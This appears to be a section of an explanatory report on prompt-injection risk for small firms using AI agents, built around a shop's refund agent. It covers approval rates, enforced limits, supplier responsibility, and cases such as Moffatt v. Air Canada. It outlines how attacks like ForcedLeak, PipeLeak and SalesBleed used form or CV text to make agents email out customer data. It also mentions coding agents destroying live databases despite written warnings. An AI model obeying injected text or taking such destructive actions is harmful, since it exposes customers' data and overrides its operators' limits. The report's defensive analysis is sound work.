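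The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be with her own files. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most approvals with its filter. The effect is still large, though, and other research is consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because users had switched on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the approval request told the user too little, for example by showing a script's name but not what it would do.

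*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a study of 12 users that oversight often lapsed without their noticing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A support manager should therefore be careful about raising the automatic refund limit just because her staff approve nearly everything.

Evidence from coding agents applies only partly to refunds. A shell command can be hard to read even for a developer, whereas anyone in a support team understands "$80 to the original card". Developers also review commands in the middle of other work, while a shop can make reviewing refunds someone's job. But a dishonest refund request is often harder to spot than a dangerous command, because it usually looks like an honest one.

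Yan's experiment is closer to business work. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or deleting an old timesheet. Participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of these, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Plain-language descriptions of the actions probably helped. But more than a third of the actions should have been refused, and people look more carefully when they keep finding problems. In a real refund queue, only one request in a hundred may be dishonest, so reviewers may be less careful.

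Asking Yan's participants for approval less often didn't make them more careful. One group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, received about 11 requests instead of 18, and blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. Setting a rule may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study doesn't establish this.

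Neither 13.6% nor 60% is a safe estimate for a particular shop. The shop can measure its own rate by queuing fake refund requests that the payment system can't pay and counting how many its staff refuse. In the earlier example of 30 false $200 refunds a day, reviewers who catch 60% leave a daily loss of $2,400, and reviewers who catch 13.6% leave about $5,200. The same uncertainty affects the human approval that the Agents Rule of Two relies on.

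### Limits that don't depend on a reviewer

Approving every refund takes a lot of staff time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 33 seconds with the best screen, and at that rate 500 refunds a day would take over four and a half hours. Customers would also wait longer, and a refund requested on Friday evening might not go out until Monday. The long queue would make reviewers less attentive, so the shop could pay for the reviews and still miss most of the false refunds.

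Staff may also look for ways around the checks. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted Anthropic's filter because constant permission requests were pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on the filter for his own coding but reviews each action when the work touches other teams. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A similar division seems sensible for refunds, with people reviewing only the few cases where it matters most.

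The remaining refunds need limits that work without human supervision. Spending limits such as the daily budget are the strongest of these, because the payment system applies them to every refund in the same way.

With delayed execution, the system accepts an action but carries it out later. The shop could hold refunds above $50 for 24 hours, during which an employee or an automatic check against returned parcels can cancel them. Instagram could have notified the owner at the old address about a reset and waited a day before letting anyone use the link. But a delay only helps if someone reads the warning. The Obama White House account had been dormant since 2017, so perhaps nobody would have read it. A delay also makes an owner whose account has been stolen wait another day to get it back.

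The shop can also choose actions that are easy to reverse, such as offering store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, or archiving a record instead of deleting it. Anthropic relies on reversibility in Claude Code, whose filter doesn't examine edits to files inside a project because the developer can review them through version control. But some actions are only partly reversible. Meta could return an account to its owner, but it couldn't undo an intruder's reading of her private messages.

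In sampling after the fact, an employee checks some of the completed refunds. If 30 refunds a day are false and the shop checks a random 5% of all refunds, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one false refund is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the employee recognises only 60% of the false refunds she checks, her chance of finding at least one is about 60% after one day and 94% after three. Sampling therefore works well against repeated attacks, but it would probably miss a single false refund, so the shop should check every large refund.

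When a computer can do the comparison, a team can check every case instead of a sample. Meta could have run a daily query that listed every reset link sent to an address not registered to the account. The list should always have been empty, so someone reading it each day might have stopped the 44-day attack after one day.

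## Why teams without security staff underestimate injection risk

Most of the controls that would stop a false refund or a misdirected reset link are ordinary software rules, which a team can usually build or request from its supplier once it knows it needs them. Many teams still leave them out. They may underestimate the chance that an outsider will steer their agent, or they may knowingly accept the risk. Information can help teams that underestimate the risk, but those that have already accepted it need a reason to reconsider. There is good evidence that small companies lack security staff, but much less evidence about what their teams believe.

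### What IBM's developers said about risk

The most detailed evidence on how developers think about agent risks comes from a June 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers. All had built agents for users and had already worked on those agents' risks. Before the interview, each developer received a list of eight principles, including "accountability" and "privacy protection and security", chose the three that worried them most about their product, and rated how relevant the related risks were. The researchers drew five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them by importance and explained the order. Finally, the developer mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls against each.

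These reasons for giving a risk less attention came up most often:

| What the developer described | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Engineering cost of reducing risks | 22 |
| Limited ownership of a risk, because another team built the component or it fell outside their role | 15 |
| Judging a risk by how robust they believed the system was | 14 |
| Loss of agent performance | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
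| No established guidance or expertise | 9 |
| Time pressure | 9 |

Most of the reasons developers give for not addressing injection risk concern resources and responsibility, and a developer can give them while understanding the risk well. One team had few engineers and built other functions first. Another depended on a tool with a known vulnerability that the tool's developers didn't consider a priority. A developer of a finance agent said "I'm the tech guy" and left regulatory concerns to the rest of the organisation.

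Confidence in the system is more likely to make teams misjudge the risk. Developers who trusted their model and tools tended to rank the related risks lower. One worried less about wrong tool calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That developer may be right about mistakes, but a model that handles legitimate requests accurately can still follow an attacker's instructions.

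The developers also ranked a risk lower when its remedy looked simple and higher when the remedy was poorly understood. For example, one developer put leaks of confidential data near the top because there were so many unpredictable ways to make the agent leak them.

Several developers were clearly thinking about attackers. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step" from prompt injection. Another had found during testing that an attacker could take over the machine the agent ran on. Of the study's participants, 18 chose privacy and security as one of their three principles, compared with 24 who chose performance and testing.

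However, the ranking task can't show how seriously the group took injection. Only one of the risks mentions injection attacks in its definition, and only six developers received that risk in their random draws.

The study has other limits. All the developers worked for one company, and they described their own behaviour. IBM has an AI ethics board and AI governance software, but the researchers didn't check how well either covers agents. Everyone in the study had worked on risks, so they were probably more alert to them than most developers.

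A company without security staff may well be worse at noticing attacks than one that has them. It is less likely to be worse at taking responsibility for the risk, because the owner of a five-person shop can hardly say that the risk belongs to another team.

### Security staff and AI safeguards in small companies

DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers the small companies missing from the IBM study. Between August and December 2025, the two UK government departments had researchers survey a random sample of 2,112 businesses, asking in each for the person most responsible for cyber security. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, this was most often the chief executive (22%), another senior manager (18%) or the owner (16%). In those with 10 to 49 employees, it was most often a general office manager (26%).

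| | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person responsible for security has an IT job | 3% | Very few | 27% | 39% |
| Has an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Gave staff security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Reviews security risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

(The first row may understate expertise in large companies, where a security chief may have passed the survey to a colleague.)

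In the same survey, 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had security practices to manage its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans. The 24% may understate how common safeguards are among adopters, because businesses that are only considering AI have little reason to have them yet. The group made up 31% of all businesses, and 21% of all businesses had already adopted AI tools. Even if every business with safeguards was an adopter, only about 35% of adopters would have them (24% × 31 ÷ 21).

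Most UK businesses that use AI probably have no security practices for it. But the question covered all kinds of AI, and a shop that uses a chatbot to draft adverts needs far fewer safeguards than one whose agent issues refunds.

The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, based on surveys from 2024, found that 49% of businesses had a basic skills gap. The 2024 edition explains that a business has such a gap when its staff responsible for security lack the confidence to carry out basic tasks, such as setting up a firewall. The figure shows how few businesses could assess an agent properly, but it doesn't show that they underestimate the danger. An office manager who admits she can't set up a firewall may be quite worried about attacks.

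Outsourcing security only partly makes up for having no security staff. Of the businesses that outsourced some of their security, 23% were not confident they could judge whether the provider was good value. A provider hired to look after laptops and email may also never hear about an agent that a support manager built in an afternoon.

There is more official advice now than when some of the IBM developers looked for it. In May 2026, national bodies and regulators jointly published guidance on AI agents and cyber security, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026). Small companies may not see it. When DSIT and the Home Office asked businesses where they had looked for information, only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's official adviser on cyber security. Among businesses that recalled some government guidance, 46% had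 done nothing in response.

### Expecting mistakes but not attacks

An experiment with programmers comes closer to measuring what people expect from an AI tool. In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 21 people wrote code with an assistant that planted security flaws in its suggestions. Seventeen said they definitely or probably considered that the assistant might make errors, but 13 said they rarely or never considered that its output might be malicious.

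Participants who gave more thought to malicious output tended to miss fewer of the planted flaws (a correlation of −0.44). How much they thought about errors was almost unrelated to how many flaws they missed (−0.07). With only 21 participants, the first result is uncertain, and it falls just short of statistical significance in one of the two tests. One participant submitted a clean version after noticing the strange code, but assumed the previous participant had left it on the clipboard.

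These were programmers facing a compromised tool. A support manager reading refund requests might think differently, and may even be more suspicious, since shops are used to dishonest customers. But the experiment shows that people can know that AI makes mistakes without considering that somebody might be steering it. A team that thinks this way would test its agent only for mistakes.

### What 100 successful tests prove

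Suppose the lamp shop's support staff write 100 typical customer messages, and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the agent fails on a proportion p of such messages, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 tests is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If an agent's true failure rate is about 3%, a team has a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 100 tests. At any higher rate, the team would have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so 3% is called the 95% upper bound. At 1,000 requests a day, a perfect result on those tests is therefore compatible with up to 30 failures a day. The team would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to one a day.

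The calculation also assumes that each test gives the team new information. If the staff wrote ten versions of each of ten situations, and the agent treats all versions of a situation alike, the hundred tests count as only ten, and the upper bound is about 26%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to messages like the ones in the test, and attackers don't send typical messages. Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary customer messages would make the agent pay a refund it shouldn't. The shop's 100 tests have a 0.1% chance of including such a message, and honest customers will send one about every 100 days. An attacker who discovers the wording can send it 100 times in a day. The team's estimate of the failure rate would be right for ordinary customers but wouldn't help predict the loss from an attack.

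Staff can learn more by trying to cheat the agent themselves, although 100 failed attempts would be evidence only about similar attacks. Testing the refund limit directly in the payment system is better, because a limit enforced there works the same way however a customer persuades the agent. A few such tests, including partial and repeated refunds, can show more about the limit than thousands of ordinary conversations with the agent.

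The arithmetic is certain, but the evidence that teams test only with cooperative users is indirect. Ten of the developers in Lee and colleagues' study found it hard to assess their agents' risks. One couldn't get enough realistic examples from a client, and another worried that controlled tests would miss unexpected events in live use. These complaints are mainly about making tests realistic, and nobody counted how many teams had tested their agents with attacks.

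### Mistaking instructions for rules

In most business software, when a manager enters a refund limit on a settings page, the system enforces it. In an agent builder, she can type "never refund more than the order value" into a text box that looks much the same, but that sentence is a request to the model, not an enforced limit. Because the agent follows it in every demonstration, she sees no sign of the difference.

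There is good evidence that teams rely on written instructions to control their agents. The IBM developers typically used them to define what their agents should and shouldn't do, and even to enforce users' permissions. SaaStr, a smaller company, relied on eleven warnings in capitals, which failed to protect its database.

The evidence that teams confuse instructions with enforced rules is weaker. Eight of the IBM developers raised the risk that an agent would violate its policies, so they understood the difference. Some of the others may have understood it too, and used instructions because that was easier than changing the connected system. SaaStr hadn't realised that its agent was working on live data, which suggests that it misunderstood its database setup rather than the limits of instructions.

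Adding a second model to check the first can create similar false confidence. Seventeen of the developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because those controls also depended on a language model. One described such a check as "another point of failure". A team without that experience could easily mistake agreement between two models for an enforced rule.

### Trusting an established supplier

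Of these possible causes, trust in suppliers has the best survey evidence. When DSIT and the Home Office asked how much security mattered in buying software, 38% of businesses said it wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. Another 12% didn't consider it at all. Only 22% considered it to a large extent, compared with 69% of large businesses.

Trusting a software supplier with security is often sensible. A company with eight employees can't inspect Microsoft's software, and would probably be less secure if it wrote its own. The supplier also usually knows far more about attacks than the customer does.

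With an agent, however, the product's safety depends partly on choices the supplier can't make. The supplier can train a model to resist injections, but it doesn't know that the lamp shop allows only one replacement per order. Standard settings may not help either, as PipeLeak may have shown sales teams whose agents could send email without approval. A team is mistaken if it treats the supplier's reputation, even a deserved one, as evidence about its own configuration.

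The survey shows that this trust is widespread, but its questions were about software in general, so it doesn't show that the trust leads to this mistake. The IBM interviews give a little support for that link, because confidence in the model and tools led developers to rank risks lower. But those developers' confidence came from their own work with the system, whereas a small shop may have only the supplier's reputation to rely on.

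### Seeing stored records as company data

Employees need a login to open the customer database, so they tend to think of its contents as the company's own information. The login restricts who can read the records, but they can still contain text written by outsiders. ForcedLeak worked because a salesperson's agent read text submitted through a public form.

Teams are most likely to underestimate injection risk when text passes through several systems. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores applicants' CVs. An applicant hides text in his CV that tells the model to approve him. The recruiter knows that applicants write their own CVs and might anticipate this. But if the system stores a summary as a "candidate profile" and a second agent later uses it to arrange interviews, the person who set up that agent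 may see only an internal record.

The published attacks prove that stored records can carry injections, but they don't show what the companies using those products believed. In the IBM study, 11 developers filtered their agents' inputs or outputs. The examples of input filters include checks on uploaded files and users' instructions, but none on records already in a company database. This only hints that developers overlook such records, because the study doesn't list every check. Of the possible causes here, this one has the weakest evidence about people's beliefs.

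Asking teams to mark every field that an outsider can write would be an easy way to get better evidence. The marked fields would also help teams apply a rule that David C recommends, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For instance, a sales agent would lose access to other leads while reading a stranger's enquiry. This would have stopped ForcedLeak, but it would also stop the agent from comparing a new lead with existing ones when a salesperson asks.

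### Waiting for a complete fix

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote his December 2025 article because he had noticed many security professionals misunderstood prompt injection. They had experience with websites and assumed it resembled SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a command in the company's database. The attacks are similar, but SQL injection has a complete fix because developers can send the command and the customer's text to the database separately.

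A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Training and filters can reduce how often attacks succeed, but he advises companies to assume that some will and to limit the damage with ordinary code. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not have a good use for a language model.

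Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can keep trying against a defence that works 99% of the time. People often tell him that such a defence is still worth having because no security measure is perfect. He replies that the fix for SQL injection works every time when developers apply it correctly, and that when someone reports a mistake, he can correct it and be fully protected again. His argument shows that a team shouldn't rely on a 99% defence alone, but the defence may still be worth having. A filter that stops 99 of 100 false refunds saves the lamp shop a lot of money if the payment system limits the loss from the hundredth.

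In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ accepts that the fix for SQL injection won't work against prompt injection but says that developers can still learn from defending against the older attack. One lesson that clearly carries over is to give the database account few permissions, which limits the harm from either attack.

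A team that expects a complete fix will probably treat the risk as temporary. It might give an agent broad permissions and wait for the supplier's patch, or it might buy a product that claims to stop injection, which David C warns against. He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after companies had built databases into many of their websites without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults.

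Tests in which attackers got past every model and nearly every published defence strongly support the technical claim. The claim that people misunderstand it rests on David C's conversations with colleagues who already knew about SQL injection. A support manager who has never heard of SQL injection can't draw the wrong lesson from it, but she may still expect a patch, as she would for any other software fault. If she reasons like the IBM developers, who ranked risks lower if they looked easy to fix, learning that no complete fix exists could make her take injection more seriously.

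### When accepting the risk is reasonable

Some teams may leave out a control because they have judged the risk correctly. The known losses are small, since the best-documented attacks on sales and office agents were researchers' demonstrations. Other security breaches also cost most companies little. When DSIT and the Home Office asked businesses about their most disruptive breach of the past year, the median cost was £0, and only the most expensive 5% cost £4,000 or more. A shop owner who has dealt with several phishing emails and lost nothing has some reason to be relaxed about security.

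But those figures are a poor guide to the risk from agents. They come mostly from phishing, they include only breaches that the businesses noticed, and most of the businesses had no AI tools. An agent that can read every customer's record also makes a different kind of loss possible. A phishing email usually has to fool an employee to do harm, but an email with injected instructions may do harm once the agent reads it.

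Companies' caution about refunds also suggests that not everyone underestimates the risk. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, customers of Salesforce's Agentforce have been reluctant to let agents take actions with financial consequences. The article gives no numbers, but its account is consistent with PYMNTS's finding that most retailers and wholesalers limit agents to look-up access. The analyst Rebecca Wettemann describes a fear that the AI will start refunding transactions by itself overnight.

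That is a fear of malfunction, since the agent she describes could do harm without an attacker. The companies may still give their agents suitable permissions, because an agent without a refund tool can't issue a false refund for any reason. But they could overlook a tool that seems harmless when it malfunctions, such as one that emails customers their own invoices.

Developers in the IBM interviews also often accepted risk knowingly. Twelve said that controls reduced performance, and one remarked that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". In the UK survey, a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer bought a new customer-record system even though someone there had pointed out that it didn't support two-factor authentication. The company may have decided that the other features mattered more, or the decision-makers may not have understood the warning.

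Accepting the risk can be rational when an enforced limit caps the loss. If the lamp shop has a $1,000 daily refund budget and detects an attack after seven days, the attack costs at most $7,000. Suppose a better check on returned parcels would prevent that loss but cost $5,000 a year. If the shop expects one such attack every ten years, the check would save an average of only $700 a year. It would pay for itself only if attacks came more often than about once every 17 months.

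The shop could easily misjudge how often attacks will come. But with the budget in place, a wrong guess costs thousands of dollars, and the shop can revise the guess after the first attack. Without an enforced limit, the shop has no figure to put in the calculation, so saying that it "accepts the risk" means very little.

The shop pays for false refunds itself, but if its agent leaks home addresses, most of the harm falls on customers who never agreed to the risk. A team that counts only the shop's losses can reject a control as too expensive even when it would be worth having once everyone's losses are counted. The team may make this mistake even if it estimated the odds correctly.

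### How to tell underestimation from acceptance

Researchers did not ask teams to estimate their risk in either the IBM interviews or the UK surveys, though those estimates are the information most needed to tell whether teams underestimate the risk or knowingly accept it. Before launch, researchers could ask a team for the worst thing an outsider could make its agent do, how many of 100 skilled attempts would succeed, and what the company would lose. Independent testers could then attack a copy of the agent. If the testers succeed 20 times and download the customer list when the team predicted one success and a $200 loss, the team underestimated the risk. A team that launched the agent after making a roughly correct prediction accepted the risk.

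Many teams might have no estimate of their injection risk, and a team can't have accepted a risk that it never considered. A dated threat model that states the maximum loss would be good evidence that a team accepted the risk, provided that someone wrote it before the launch.

To test whether information changes decisions, researchers could show some teams, chosen at random, a successful injection against their own agent, and show the others an ordinary mistake that costs the same amount. If the first group removes more permissions, its members probably hadn't taken attackers into account. Both groups need to see a costly failure because any vivid demonstration may frighten a team into cutting permissions it needs.

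Teams can more easily compare the agent's limits with the company's existing rules for employees. If the lamp shop requires a manager's signature when a new employee refunds more than $50, but lets the agent refund $200 without approval, the team should be able to explain the difference. It might have evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes. If its only evidence is 100 tests in which nobody tried to deceive the agent, it has probably overlooked dishonest customers, whom the employee's limit was partly meant to guard against.

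To judge whether accepting the risk is reasonable, teams also need to know how often real attacks succeed and what they cost. Insurers could help, since 47% of UK businesses have some insurance against cyber security risks. Their claims data would be most useful if they also recorded how many customers run agents and what those agents can do, because ten claims from 100 companies would suggest a much higher risk than ten from 100,000. The data would still omit thefts that nobody noticed, so a low number of claims would be better evidence that little money was stolen than that few customer records were copied.

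## What the supplier and the deploying company each answer for

A small company that trusts an established supplier with security needs to know which parts the supplier has taken on. For an agent, that depends partly on whose servers it runs on. Some suppliers now publish how they divide responsibility with their customers, but they have an interest in how it is divided, and a court or regulator may divide it differently.

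### Who runs the agent

OpenAI's guide for security chiefs distinguishes two main arrangements. Either the deployer runs the agent on infrastructure it controls and takes only the model from the supplier, or the supplier also runs the agent. The table shows who does what under each arrangement.

| Task | Deployer runs the agent | Supplier runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model and process the text sent to it | Supplier | Supplier |
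| Secure the servers and software the agent runs on | Deployer | Supplier |
| Protect stored credentials | Deployer | Supplier, if its platform stores them |
| Decide which data and systems the agent can reach | Deployer | Deployer |
| Decide who can use the agent and what authority it has | Deployer | Deployer |
| Decide which actions need approval | Deployer | Deployer |

(OpenAI doesn't list every task in the middle column. The deployer's duty to require approvals there follows from its running everything except the model.)

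With a hosted agent, the lamp shop therefore has less technical work, but it still makes every decision about what the agent may do. Suppose the supplier stores the agent's credential for the shop's order system, and a thief steals it from the supplier's servers. The supplier is responsible for failing to protect the credential. But if the credential also allowed price changes, which the agent never needed to make, the shop is responsible for the damage the thief does by changing prices.

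Many agents run partly on the supplier's systems and partly on the customer's. A supplier's agent might reach a shop's order system through a connector, a small program on the shop's own server. OpenAI says a customer-managed connector stays the customer's responsibility even when a remote agent sends the request. If the order system has no limit on replacements, the shop has to fix that under any arrangement.

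An update may let a connector change records it could previously only read. OpenAI expects the deployer to keep the new action blocked until someone has reviewed it. That is a lot to ask of a support manager, who may not know that an update happened. The supplier could make this much easier by leaving new actions switched off until the customer enables them.

The arrangement also affects what a deployer can do during an attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from specialists at AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, who recommend several containment steps at once, including cancelling credentials, suspending sessions and blocking outgoing traffic. A shop with a hosted agent can cancel a credential that its own order system issued, but it probably can't block traffic leaving the supplier's servers, and the supplier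 may have the only full log. OpenAI advises deployers to find out what evidence a supplier can provide, which the shop should do before it signs up.

OpenAI's general rule is that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. Its guide does not specify how much responsibility the supplier has when its model follows a prompt injection, or when the harm comes from a risky default setting that the customer never changed.

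### What other suppliers expect of customers

The AWS and SANS guidance also makes the deployer responsible for the decisive controls, and advises never treating the model as one of them. The company's existing access system should limit each search to what the user may see and filter the results before the model reads them. A separate program should check every tool call and refuse anything the company hasn't expressly allowed.

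Salesforce likewise lets customers set their own rules for which prompts its Trust Layer, a protective layer around the model, allows or blocks. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce also divided responsibility for the list of approved web addresses. Its services enforce the list, but each customer's administrators have to add the right domains. The expired domain that made ForcedLeak possible was on Salesforce's own list. If an administrator approves a domain and its owner lets it lapse, the customer's list could have the same weakness.

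So all three suppliers expect the customer to decide what the agent can access and do. This suits the suppliers, but it is also sensible, since they don't know each customer's rules.

A supplier is harder to defend when its own advice points the customer towards a weak control. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a page for developers using its Agent Builder, gives the example of an agent that offers a refund it shouldn't. It says the best way to reduce this risk is to strengthen the prompt with clear policies and examples, but OpenAI's guide for security chiefs calls instructions alone a weak defence. The developer page is probably older, since it recommends GPT-5, but a product team building a refund agent is more likely to read it.

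The same page tells developers to keep tool approvals on so that end users can confirm every operation. That works when an assistant acts on the user's own files, but in a shop's support chat the end user is the customer, who would be approving her own refund. The shop must have an employee approve it instead, which the page does not mention.

### Product defect or customer setting

Microsoft and Salesforce assigned responsibility differently for two very similar attacks, ShareLeak and PipeLeak. In both, an attacker entered text in a form, and the agent emailed customer data to the attacker. Microsoft treated ShareLeak as a defect in its product and gave it an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, while Salesforce attributed the PipeLeak leak to the customer's configuration. CSO Online reports that one of the two flaws, evidently PipeLeak, didn't qualify for a catalogue entry.

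The difference had some basis. Copilot Studio had joined the form's text to the agent's instructions without cleaning it, which is an identifiable fault in Microsoft's code. In PipeLeak, the agent used an email tool it was allowed to use, with the optional approval step switched off. But customers who relied on the public catalogue would have learned about ShareLeak, which needed no action from them, and missed PipeLeak, which they could have stopped by changing a setting.

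The customer may still have work to do after the supplier accepts and repairs a fault. Salesforce said its ForcedLeak patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The patches didn't remove injected text already in sales records. The Hacker News passed on advice that customers search their existing leads for suspicious submissions and check new input more strictly. Asking customers to search their leads is reasonable, since they are better placed than the supplier to recognise an odd enquiry. Input checks are less reliable, for the same reasons that any injection filter is unreliable.

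Responsibility is easier to divide for SalesBleed, the attack that bypassed the approved-address list. Only Salesforce could repair its own control, and it did so in August 2026, after Zenity reported the flaw in June. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, Zenity noted that it could have used its injection to request any data the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical setup includes accounts and contacts. The supplier's flaw let the data out, and the access the customer had granted determined how much could leave.

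A deployer can also connect two suppliers' products in a way that neither supplier set up. For a 2025 demonstration, Zenity copied the design of an agent at the consultancy McKinsey and connected it to a Salesforce test system. An injection then made the agent reveal complete customer records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. The agent ran on Microsoft's platform, and Microsoft confirmed that this particular injection no longer works. Zenity, which sells protection for agents, warned that more than 3,500 other public-facing agents were still open to similar attacks. Microsoft can block an injection on its platform, and Salesforce can enforce permissions on its records, but the deployer chose to give a public-facing agent access to those records.

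### Whose decision is a default setting?

PipeLeak raised the question most sharply, because the approval step existed and customers could have switched it on.

The best argument for holding the supplier responsible is that only the supplier deliberately chose the setting. A sales team that accepts the standard settings hasn't weighed the risk of unapproved emails and may not know that the setting exists. The supplier sees attacks on many customers and can protect all of them with one change. Claw Times reports that Salesforce later made human confirmation the default for agents' emails, so the safer default was evidently feasible. The UK government survey found that many businesses trust established suppliers with security, and a supplier that benefits from this trust should expect customers to keep its defaults.

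The strongest argument for holding the customer responsible is that no default suits every agent. An agent that sends order confirmations to the address on file hardly needs a person to approve each one, and a company that wants replies to go out overnight can't use an agent that has to wait for approval. Only the customer knows which data the agent holds and who might receive its emails. Changing defaults can also break agents that already work. TechNadu warned of such disruption when Salesforce made its approved-address list compulsory.

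Capsule, which found PipeLeak, blamed insecure defaults but also objected that manual approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. It wanted a default that prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's goals, which no supplier can currently guarantee. Salesforce could instead require confirmation for outgoing emails, which is less elegant but feasible.

The supplier seems more responsible for a setting that nobody at the customer has considered, particularly if the action it allows is hard to reverse. Responsibility should pass to the customer once someone there turns off the protection after a warning that explains what could happen. Under this rule, a PipeLeak victim in early 2026 would have had a fair complaint against Salesforce, but a company that has since turned off email confirmation for convenience would have a much weaker one.

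The rule still leaves much open to dispute. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by a security vendor, says that custom actions can send emails and call outside services without confirmation unless the operator turns confirmation on for each action. Even if the new email default covers all such emails, it may not cover calls to outside services, which can also carry data out. In Copilot Studio, the control that stops agents from using their builders' credentials is also off by default. Suppliers thus keep making decisions like the one in PipeLeak, and a deployer that wants to be safe should check the setting for each tool, whoever would be to blame.

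### A chatbot's promise: Moffatt v. Air Canada

The law starts from the harmed person's complaint against a company, and the way a supplier's guide divides responsibility doesn't settle that complaint. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But its answer linked to a page where the airline said it didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt booked flights and applied within days, and the airline refused.

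He won on negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the company owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

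The case is a good guide to false statements by an agent, with some reservations. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so it didn't hold that a company is liable for every error. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't produce. The decision doesn't cover who supplied the chatbot.

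This argument hardly covers attacks. If an outsider's injection makes the lamp shop's agent give an honest customer false information, she could try the argument, but the shop would probably reply that it had taken reasonable precautions. A customer who talks the agent into promising him a free lamp would struggle to show that he reasonably relied on the promise. If an attacker steals customers' addresses, the victims haven't relied on any statement, so their claim would need a different legal basis.

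### California's rule on autonomous AI

Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy organisation.

The law removes a defence but doesn't create a new kind of claim. A plaintiff still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else. Business groups had worried that the bill would exclude evidence on these points, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records, but the final text expressly allows it.

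The practical change may be small, since the committee's analysis identified no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada, which it quotes as calling the chatbot a separate legal entity. That phrase was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument, as the airline hadn't explained its reasoning.

The law matters most when an agent does damage without an attacker. If a car rental company had sued PocketOS in California over deleted bookings, PocketOS couldn't have defended itself by saying the coding agent acted on its own. It could still have argued that Railway, which hosted the database, or Cursor, which supplied the agent, shared the fault.

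After an injection, the deployer would want to argue almost the reverse, that a criminal steered the agent. California doesn't bar that argument. The victim might answer that the deployer should have foreseen the attack, which gets easier to show as suppliers put warnings in writing. OpenAI calls prompt injections "common and dangerous" on its developer page and says that its recommended measures don't fully remove the risk. The deployer could blame the supplier for an unsafe default, and the supplier could blame the deployer for granting the agent too much access. AB 316 therefore allows the dispute over PipeLeak to continue in court but doesn't settle who should win.

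### UK consumer law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) goes further in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which says a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for an employee's actions, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance shows what the CMA expects, but the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that it isn't legally binding.

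A company that buys an agent also has a duty to check it. The CMA says a business may break the law if it doesn't make sure its supplier has taken appropriate steps to train the agent to comply. Small companies seem poorly prepared for this, since few review even the security risks from their suppliers.

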